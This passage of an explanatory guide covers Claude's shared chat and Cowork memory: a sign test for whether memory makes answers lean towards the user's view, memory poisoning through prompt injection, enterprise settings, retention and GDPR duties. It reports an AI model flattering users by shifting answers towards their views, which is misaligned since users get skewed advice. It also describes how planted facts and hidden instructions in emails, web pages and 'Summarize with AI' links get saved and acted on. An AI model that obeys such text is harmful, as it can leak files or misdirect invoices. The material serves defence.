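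Suppose the judge sees a difference in 10 of the 20 pairs, and in 9 of these the answer with memory leans more towards the user's view. The sign test, a simple statistical test for paired comparisons, sets aside the 10 pairs without a difference. If memory had no effect on the direction, each of the remaining pairs would be like a coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible results of ten tosses, 10 have exactly nine heads and 1 has ten, so a result of at least nine heads has a probability of 11/1,024. A two-sided test also counts results that are equally lopsided in the other direction:

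*p* = 2 × 11/1,024 ≈ 0.02

| Split among 10 differing pairs | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0.002 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.02 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.11 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.34 |

Claude's answers vary from one chat to the next even with the same settings, but random variation should shift about as many pairs one way as the other. If memory made no difference to the direction, a split of 9 to 1 or more would occur in about 2% of such tests, so this result is fairly good evidence that memory shifted these answers towards the user's view.

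The 2% is not the probability that memory has no effect. It also doesn't show that the effect was large. The judge saw no difference in half of the pairs, and may have noticed only slight changes of tone in the rest. The result applies only to this user's entries, the model they used and the kind of question they chose. Repeating the test until it gives a low *p*, or trying several ways of scoring and reporting the best one, would make the 2% unreliable.

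The test is too small to find moderate effects reliably, so a result of 7 to 3 would not show that memory is harmless. If memory pushed three out of four differing answers towards the user's view on average, 10 differing pairs would split at least 9 to 1 only about 24% of the time. A user who gets an unclear result can add more questions, but should decide how many before looking at the answers.

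The same method can test whether memory helps with everyday work. The user replaces the questions that have objective answers with 20 ordinary tasks, such as drafting an update or planning a meeting, and the judge picks the version that needs fewer corrections. If memory does well on this test but badly on the first, the user has a good reason to keep it on for drafting and turn it off for advice.

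If the first test shows a shift, the user can correct the entries that seem responsible and run it again. The second run should include all 20 questions. Some of the 9 answers that leaned the user's way will have done so by chance, so repeating only those 9 questions would probably show less of a lean even if the correction had changed nothing.

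## Keeping outside material from planting false memories

Claude's memory can also contain things the user never said or believed. Cowork reads websites, emails and files as it works, most of them written by other people. If Claude saves a false statement from one of these as a fact about the user, the error can affect later conversations.

### From prompt injection to memory poisoning

A language model receives the user's request and the material to work on as one stream of text, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions to follow. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and a model that reads them may obey them instead of the user. Days after Cowork launched in January 2026, The Decoder reported that the security company PromptArmor had demonstrated such an attack. A file with hidden instructions, placed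 in a folder the user had connected, could get Cowork to steal files.

That attack worked within one task and did not involve memory. An injected instruction normally stops having any effect when the task ends, because the next conversation starts without the text that contained it. Memory poisoning removes this limit. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice.

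For this to work, the assistant has to save the false entry, recall it in a later conversation and then act on it:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(recalled, if saved) × P(used, if recalled)

The extra steps give the attack more chances to fail, but they also make it harder to notice. A user who gets bad advice in December has little reason to suspect a web page that Claude read in September. The false entry can also look like an ordinary update, such as "Dana's email address has changed", rather than an instruction.

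Joining chat and Cowork memory gave false entries more ways to spread. Suppose an office manager asks Cowork to compare three caterers' websites, and hidden text on one of them leads Claude to save a memory that her office prefers that caterer. When she later asks for lunch ideas in chat, Claude may recommend it. A false entry from a document she uploads in chat can also affect a Cowork task that can send emails.

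### Tests on Claude

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to show memory poisoning in the memory that chat and Cowork share. The closest evidence is from May 2026, before Anthropic introduced individual entries. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which the attacker controlled only a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code. They hid requests in the document and checked whether a model handling it saved a false memory. In 500 cases the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and in 200 it was meant to change what an agent does.

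| Model | Saved false preferences and beliefs | Saved false instructions for agents | Saved false preferences and beliefs, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 2.6% |

Claude was the most resistant of the six models, and a simpler attack, hidden in a fake customer review, never worked on it. The percentages in the last column are for an attack that the researchers adapted to two defences: an instruction not to update memory from outside material alone, and clear markers around the document. With only the instruction, Claude still saved something all 70 times that users directly asked it to remember a fact.

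Pulipaka and colleagues tested the attack outside the laboratory by trying 25 documents on Claude's public website with Sonnet 4.6, and 24 of them planted the false memory. They had chosen only documents that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that poisoning was possible in the real product at the time, but not how often it would work.

False memories mostly affected later requests on a related subject. In 100 such cases with false preferences, Sonnet 4.6 saved 72% of the preferences. A separate model that managed the memories recalled 87.5% of those saved, and Claude used 82.5% of those recalled. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 52%. The overall rate for false agent instructions was 3%, because Claude rarely saved them. When the later request was unrelated, none of the attacks on Claude succeeded from start to finish.

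These rates may be too high or too low for Claude today, because Anthropic has since released newer models and changed how Claude saves memories. The product around the model strongly affects the rate. In a sample of 100 cases, Sonnet 4.6 saved 77% of the false memories in a setup modelled on ChatGPT's, 36% in one modelled on Claude's and 9% in one modelled on Gemini's. The setups differed in their system prompts and in how the model received documents and saved memories.

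According to the blog post *When the AI Forgets What It Knows*, Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco found a way to poison Claude Code's memory across projects, sessions and restarts, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.50. Claude Code's memory is separate from the one chat and Cowork share, so the flaw and its fix are weak evidence about the shared memory.

### What makes other agents easier or harder to poison

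Some early attacks assumed more access than a stranger would have. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) makes this criticism of MINJA, a 2025 attack that requires the attacker to interact with the agent directly. An outsider can't do that with someone else's Claude account without breaking into it. Torres and colleagues used only emails and calendar invitations, which anyone can send. They tested five memory designs with four models, none of them Claude. The agents saved about 98% of the false information, and it influenced their later behaviour about 60% of the time. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends mail meant for that colleague to the attacker.

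How readily an agent saves and recalls things greatly affects how often planted memories work. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved 34% of the false entries and Hermes saved 67%. Of the saved entries, 17% affected a later session in OpenClaw and 65% did in Hermes. Averaged over the types of attack, about 5% of attempts in OpenClaw and 43% in Hermes succeeded at both steps. Hermes saves more freely and puts its memory into every session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry before using it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which of the two agents Claude's memory resembles more.

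A memory full of ordinary material can also weaken an attack. Yang and colleagues gave agents long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and planted one false item. With GPT-5.6 Luna and five open-source memory systems, the item changed later behaviour in 15% to 46% of the series, and in 30% to 71% after the researchers refined it for each system. In a separate test, they mixed the tasks and started with about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory. One system, Letta, never acted on the false item, but another, Memora, still did so at least once in 45% of the series.

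Filters built to catch prompt injection are worse at catching false facts. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for injections, it caught 85% of the commanding messages but only 6% of the polite ones.

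Checking what an agent saves and recalls worked better. Torres and colleagues combined a strict checklist for saving with a second check at recall, and the attacks' average success rate fell below 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B. The agents lost little accuracy on their normal work. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about the checks.

Such rules are harder to apply to a product like Cowork than the results suggest. The safest rule, saving only what the user has typed, would exclude a client's email about a new deadline, and remembering that kind of information is one of the main reasons to give Cowork a memory.

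### Companies that already try it

Microsoft (2026) found that ordinary businesses were already trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Its security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in industries including health, finance and legal services. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Someone who clicks one expects a summary, but the prompt also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools make these buttons easy to add to a website.

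Such links can open Claude and other assistants. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and said the attempts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time. It gave no success rate for Claude.

Unlike the attacks in the experiments, these links put their text in the user's own message, so markers around outside documents would not help. If a link opens Claude with text already in the message box, the user should read all of it before sending and delete any request to remember something.

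### Anthropic's stated protections

As of 27 November 2026, Anthropic says it protects Cowork against prompt injection with model training and content classifiers (automated checks for suspicious material). It also says the risk of an attack is "non-zero". For web browsing, it adds a blocklist of high-risk sites and a safety check on every action. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, an August 2026 guide for the college's users, says Claude always asks permission before it permanently deletes a file.

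These measures should prevent some poisoning, because an injection that Claude recognises is less likely to get into memory. They may be less effective against a false statement that contains no instruction. Anthropic's memory article doesn't mention memory poisoning or say whether Claude treats entries from web pages differently from those the user dictated.

### Precautions for tasks that read outside material

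The four precautions below are in order of priority. Turning memory off comes first because it is the only one that stops Claude from saving anything from the task.

| Precaution | Cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Turn memory off for the task | Claude doesn't know the user's preferences or projects | Prompt injection during the task; text that chat search finds later |
| Limit connected services and folders | The user has to supply some material by hand | False statements in the material that remains |
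| Require approval for consequential actions | Interruptions; the user can't leave a task to run alone | Bad advice, and entries that Claude saves without asking |
| Review entries afterwards | A few minutes per task | Plausible false entries; anything Claude has already done |

The **Memory off** switch suits tasks where Claude needs to know little about the user, such as comparing suppliers' websites or summarising a stranger's report. The user has to set it before the first message. Chat search can still find the conversation, so if a source looked suspicious, it is safer to delete the conversation once the work is done.

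Email is awkward because anyone can write to the user, but Claude needs context to answer well. One compromise is to handle email in a separate project with "Use account memory" off. A false entry could still affect later work in that project, but it should not spread to other chats through memory.

**Connecting fewer sources** reduces both the number of places a false statement can come from and the damage an injection can do. A task that compares caterers, for example, doesn't need the company's mailbox or its contracts folder. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can also restrict network access, but Anthropic notes that these limits don't apply to web search, web fetch, connectors or Claude in Chrome, which leaves much of the outside text that Cowork reads unrestricted.

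Cowork has two approval modes, "Manually approve" and "Automatically approve". In the Chrome side panel, where Claude is likely to read unfamiliar websites, new tasks on Team and Enterprise plans start in automatic mode by default, but members can switch to manual approval in any session. Manual approval helps only if the user checks the details, because a message to "Dana" based on a planted contact entry would show the right name but go to the wrong address.

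Approval also doesn't work well for scheduled tasks, which run when nobody is watching. Dartmouth recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summaries, and reviewing the results after each run. Low-risk tasks can do less, but one that summarizes an inbox every day still reads text from strangers and can save some of it to memory.

After the task, the user can check the list under "Topics" for new entries, which are easier to spot with a copy of the list saved beforehand. The list may be incomplete, as it was when Jarin and colleagues tested Claude in the summer. Anyone who had memory off for the task can skip this check.

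### Signs of a planted entry

The clearest sign of a planted memory is an entry that benefits someone other than the user. It might state a preference for a supplier the user has never chosen, or describe an unfamiliar website as a trusted source. A standing instruction the user never gave is more serious, especially one to copy someone in on emails, upload files or skip a security check. New contact or payment details are also worth checking with the person concerned, through a phone number the user already had. Claude's behaviour can be a sign too, for example if it keeps bringing up the same brand.

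Most odd entries probably have an innocent explanation, such as Claude misreading a remark or the user forgetting one. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give its sources. The answer can provide a lead, but Claude may not know where an entry came from, and a plausible answer doesn't prove the entry is genuine.

If the office manager finds an entry that says her office always uses a caterer she has never heard of, she can do the following:

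1. She stops any running or scheduled tasks that could use the entry.
2. She copies its text into a document outside Claude and notes the date. On a work account, she also tells her security team, because the organisation's logs don't record members' edits to memory.
3. She deletes the entry under "Topics" rather than asking Claude in chat to forget it.
4. She checks her other entries, her project memories and recent files for the same claim.
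5. She looks for the source, starting with tasks that read outside material shortly before the entry appeared. She deletes the conversation and removes the file or link, so that Claude doesn't read it again.
6. She checks what Claude has done since then, including emails it sent and recommendations she followed.
7. She reports the case to Anthropic, then checks "Topics" again after her next few tasks.

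Step 4 is necessary because false entries can multiply. When an agent acts on one, it may repeat the claim in a saved record of what it did. In the first test by Yang and colleagues, before they refined the attacks, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that recalled the false information drew at least partly on entries written or changed after the original. Deleting only the original would have left those entries in place.

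If she finds several suspicious entries and can't tell which others are genuine, a full reset of her memory is justified.

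## Managing memory for an organisation

On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether memory is available and, in some cases, how long entries last. Within those limits, members control what their memory contains. A member who finds a suspicious entry can open and delete it, but an owner can't.

### The owner's four decisions

These are the settings as of late November 2026, in the order in which an owner would normally decide them.

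| Decision | Team default | Enterprise default | What members decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is memory available? | Yes | Yes | Whether to use it |
| May members store sensitive topics? | Off in August; check now | Off in August; check now | Whether to opt in |
| May Cowork run in the cloud? | Yes | No | Which tasks to run there |
| How long does Claude keep data? | Indefinitely | Indefinitely, unless the owner sets a period | What to delete earlier |

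Owners can turn memory off for everyone in Organization settings > Capabilities, but they can't turn it on for an individual. On Enterprise plans, a member whose role is "Custom" also needs a custom role that includes memory, so a missing permission may be why one person can't find the setting.

Sensitive topics have a separate control. Even if the owner allows them, Claude saves nothing in those categories until a member opts in. In August, Anthropic said this control was off by default. The November rules don't give a default.

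The third decision is whether chat and Cowork share memory. If they are still separate modes, this depends on the "Run Cowork in the cloud" setting in Organization settings > Cowork. On Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic, the owner has to turn the setting on and then give a group access through custom roles. An Enterprise organisation that has kept the separate modes and never changed this setting therefore has memory only in chat. The merged interface has no local tasks, so an owner who turns on that interface can expect agent tasks to use members' memory.

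Only Enterprise owners can set a custom retention period, after which Claude deletes data automatically. Team organisations depend on members to delete their own entries.

### Defaults before and after 31 October 2026

In August 2026, members had to turn memory on themselves, but reports differed on whether the owner had to enable it first. The Next Web noted that David Gewirtz of ZDNET had described memory as off for the whole organisation. According to Anthropic's help article at the end of August, the owner's switch was also off by default, which supports Gewirtz's account.

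By 22 November, the owner's switch was on by default, and the member's default depended on the organisation's age:

| Organisation | Does memory start on for members? |
|---|---|
| Created before 31 October 2026 | No |
| Created on or after 31 October 2026 (Pacific Time) | Yes, unless the member has turned it off before with the same account |
| HIPAA-enabled, of any age | No |
| On Claude's government platforms, of any age | No |
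| Claude for Teachers, of any age | No |

The default memory setting depends on when an organisation was created, and upgrading its plan doesn't change that date. A Team organisation created in 2025 that moves to Enterprise in December 2026 keeps the older default. If the same company creates a second organisation now, memory will normally be on by default for its members.

HIPAA is the US law that protects health information. Anthropic says that memory is off by default in HIPAA-enabled organisations, but also that the new memory isn't available at all to organisations with HIPAA or public-sector agreements. Some of these organisations may still have legacy memory, which would explain why Anthropic mentions a default. There is a separate obstacle to sharing memory with Cowork, because no setting can turn on Cowork in the cloud once an organisation has applied the HIPAA configuration to Cowork's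 local mode.

The new default weakens The Next Web's point in August that companies could leave the decision about memory to their compliance teams. In an organisation that signs up today, Claude can start saving entries in a member's first chat. An owner who wants to review memory first should turn it off before inviting anyone.

### Turning memory off for everyone

Guides written in August 2026 may be wrong about what happens when an owner turns memory off. At that time, this immediately and permanently deleted every member's entries. The rule has since changed:

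| After the owner turns memory off | 31 August 2026 | 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing entries | Claude deletes them all at once | They remain |
| Use of entries | None | None, except in some projects |
| Members' access to their entries | None | None, so they can't view or delete them |
| If the owner turns memory on again | Members start from scratch | Claude can use the old entries again |

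An owner who relies on the old rule to delete client data will leave all of it in place. The new rule is better for a temporary stop, such as while a security team investigates a planted entry, because it preserves the evidence and nobody loses months of context.

To delete everyone's entries immediately, an owner has to ask members to reset their memory before turning memory off. The owner can't check the result in the settings, but a data export should show what remains.

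The switch has no effect on Claude Tag or Claude Science, and Anthropic doesn't say which projects continue to use their own memory.

### Example: a 90-day retention period

In August, memory was not available to organisations with a custom retention agreement. Under the November rules, these organisations can use memory if they are on the merged interface. A retention period that covers chats also applies to account memory.

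Suppose an Enterprise organisation sets a 90-day period. On 1 December 2026 (day 0), a buyer mentions in a chat that Priya is the new contact at a supplier, and Claude saves this. The organisation also has a project for the supplier's contract.

| What Claude stores | Last event that counts | Due for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The entry about Priya | Saved on day 0 (1 December) | After day 90 (1 March 2027) |
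| The same entry, if Claude updates it | Updated on day 80 (19 February) | After day 170 (20 May) |
| The chat where the buyer mentioned her | Last message on day 0 | After day 90 (1 March) |
| Memory in the contract project, if the 90 days also cover projects | Last message in the project on day 60 (30 January) | After day 150 (30 April), with the project |
| Memory in the contract project, if they cover only chats | None | When someone deletes the project |

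Deletion doesn't happen at an exact moment. Anthropic runs a daily process that can take several days to remove large amounts of data.

An entry's retention period restarts when the entry changes. Anthropic doesn't say whether using an entry also restarts it, so a preference that Claude applies every day but never rewrites would presumably expire after day 90. Members can put lasting preferences in their profile settings. An update may not protect the whole entry, because Claude can remove old parts and keep the rest. If the entry about Priya also includes the supplier's delivery times, those times could disappear in March even though Claude updated her phone number in February.

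Projects are the largest gap in a retention policy that covers only chats. By default, Claude keeps projects indefinitely, and the retention period for chats doesn't apply to the chats or memory inside them. Owners can't stop members from creating projects in Cowork, so anyone can unintentionally move work outside the 90-day limit. An owner who wants the limit to apply everywhere should set a retention period for projects too. Sending a message in a project restarts its period, but opening it to read doesn't.

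A new retention period also applies to entries made before the owner set it, and nobody can recover what it deletes, so members should get a warning and time to copy what they need. The same period applies to everyone. In Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for people who introduce Claude at work, a fictional company called Pluto adopts the shorter period its payments team requires, although other teams would have chosen a longer one.

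Anthropic says the retention period applies to the memory of "current members". It doesn't say what happens to the entries of people who have left, so an owner should ask Anthropic before relying on the retention period to delete those entries.

### What owners can see

Owners can't view or edit a member's entries in the settings. But data exports include those entries, even when memory is off, so the employer can still read them.

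| Record | Who can get it | What it contains about memory |
|---|---|---|
| "Topics" in the member's settings | The member, while memory is on | The current entries |
| Audit log (Enterprise only) | Owners, for the past 180 days | Owners' changes to the memory controls, but not members' edits |
| Compliance API | Holders of an access key | Conversations that may have led to an entry |
| Full data export | Primary Owner | The entries themselves |

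Enterprise organisations can use the Compliance API to retrieve conversations and activity records for legal and security reviews. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* explains how to retrieve all three, but doesn't describe a way to retrieve memory entries.

Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists the personal settings whose changes are recorded in the compliance log. Memory isn't one of them, so the log probably doesn't show when a member turned memory on. The log does record changes to a user's private Claude Code memory if that memory syncs to Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could presumably log edits to the shared memory too.

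A memory entry can reveal more about an employee than the chat it came from. A Primary Owner would have to read many conversations to learn that someone is moving house after a separation, but an entry may state it in one line. If the employee deletes the chat, the Compliance API returns it without its content, but the entry stays in memory and appears in later exports. For employees who want to keep private matters from their employer, a personal account is a better choice than an incognito chat at work.

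The audit log gives employees some protection against secret exports. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, it records when someone starts an export of the organisation's data and when the export finishes. But ordinary members can't read the log, so it protects them only if another owner reads it.

### Example: investigating a planted entry

A finance clerk's Cowork task has sent three invoices to an unknown address, and the security team suspects a false memory. They want to know what the entry said, when it appeared and where it came from. Because members' edits leave no trace in the log, the team should secure the evidence before anyone cleans up:

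1. They ask the clerk to pause her memory and not to edit or delete anything. If other members may have the same entry, an owner turns memory off for the whole organisation.
2. The Primary Owner exports the organisation's data, which includes the text of the entry. A custom retention period continues to run while memory is off, so this shouldn't wait.
3. The team retrieves the clerk's recent conversations and Cowork sessions through the Compliance API and searches them for the address.
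4. Once they have copies, the clerk turns memory back on and deletes the entry.

Step 3 offers the best chance of finding the source. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that session transcripts contain the user's prompts, Claude's responses, and the inputs and results of its tools. If Claude read the address on a web page or in an email, the text should be in a tool result. By default, the API cuts each text entry in a result to 10,000 bytes, so the team should request the longer version, which allows up to about 1 MiB.

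Transcripts don't include Claude's thinking, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they show Claude reading or writing memory. A team could find out in advance by asking Claude to remember an invented fact and then retrieving that session's transcript. If it shows the save, the team can also use transcripts to find out when a planted entry was saved.

Some of this works only if the organisation prepared for it. The Compliance API records activity from the day the Primary Owner turns it on, and it captures sessions on members' own computers only while it is on. Nobody can recover the content of a chat a member has deleted. Team plans have no audit log, so the investigation would depend mainly on the export and the clerk's own account.

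### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any memory entry about an identifiable person, although it doesn't mention AI memory specifically. This includes entries about colleagues and clients, as well as those about the member whose memory it is. The UK has a very similar law.

The duties fall mainly on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The employer will usually be the controller for entries that employees create at work. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. *API and data retention* describes Anthropic as the processor for its API, but this doesn't cover the Team and Enterprise apps, so owners should check their contract.

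The middle column of the table summarises the law. The right-hand column is an inference about Claude's memory, and a regulator or court might disagree with it.

| GDPR rule | What the law says | What probably follows for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | Collect data for specified purposes and don't use it in ways incompatible with them | Keep unrelated work in projects with "Use account memory" off |
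| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Keep data that identifies people no longer than the purposes require | Set a retention period or a schedule for reviewing entries |
| Access, Article 15 | Give people a copy of their data on request, normally within a month | Include memory entries in the search |
| Erasure, Article 17 | Erase data without undue delay where a legal ground applies, subject to exceptions | Have a way to reach every member who may hold an entry |
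| Special categories, Article 9 | Don't process data on health, religion, politics and similar matters unless an exception applies | Leave sensitive topics off unless there is a clear need |

Purpose limitation is the hardest of these to reconcile with a shared memory, which is useful because it carries information from one task to another. Suppose an HR manager asks Claude for help with a colleague's repeated absences and later uses Cowork to propose people for a promotion. If Claude has saved a note about the absences, that note could affect the proposal. The law doesn't forbid every new use of data, but an employer would struggle to defend this one.

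The storage rule doesn't specify a number of days, so a 90-day period doesn't guarantee compliance. Frequent updates can keep an entry stored for years. Entries that remain after an owner has permanently turned memory off also have no obvious purpose.

Access requests are difficult because owners can't search members' memories in the settings. If a client asks what a company with 200 Claude users holds about her, the relevant entries could be in any user's memory. The owners would have to ask all 200 members or search a full export, which contains a lot of data about other people.

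Erasure depends even more on the member's cooperation, because Anthropic describes no way for an owner to delete one member's entry. Members can't delete entries while memory is off for the organisation, so an owner should deal with any open erasure request before turning it off. If a member is unavailable, the owner can ask Anthropic for help. Where Anthropic is the processor, Article 28 requires the contract to provide for help with such requests.

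A member's opt-in to sensitive topics may not be valid consent under Article 9 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. The opt-in also can't count as consent from a colleague whose illness the member mentions.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) came closest to these questions in its January 2026 report on agentic AI, which explores future risks and isn't formal guidance. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they use. The risks it lists include purposes so broad that an agent can do almost anything, agents using more personal data than a task needs, and personal information becoming concentrated in assistants. All three are relevant to a memory that an agent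 shares with chat, though the report doesn't assess Claude's memory.

Article 30 of the GDPR requires organisations, with an exception for some smaller ones, to keep records of their processing activities, including the categories of personal data and, where possible, the planned time limits for erasure. It doesn't require an inventory of every entry. The Next Web goes a little beyond this wording when it says that European companies have to document what personal data their tools retain. The €825 million fine for Uber in August 2026, which The Next Web also mentions, concerned automated decision-making, so it is weak evidence of the legal risk of Claude's memory.
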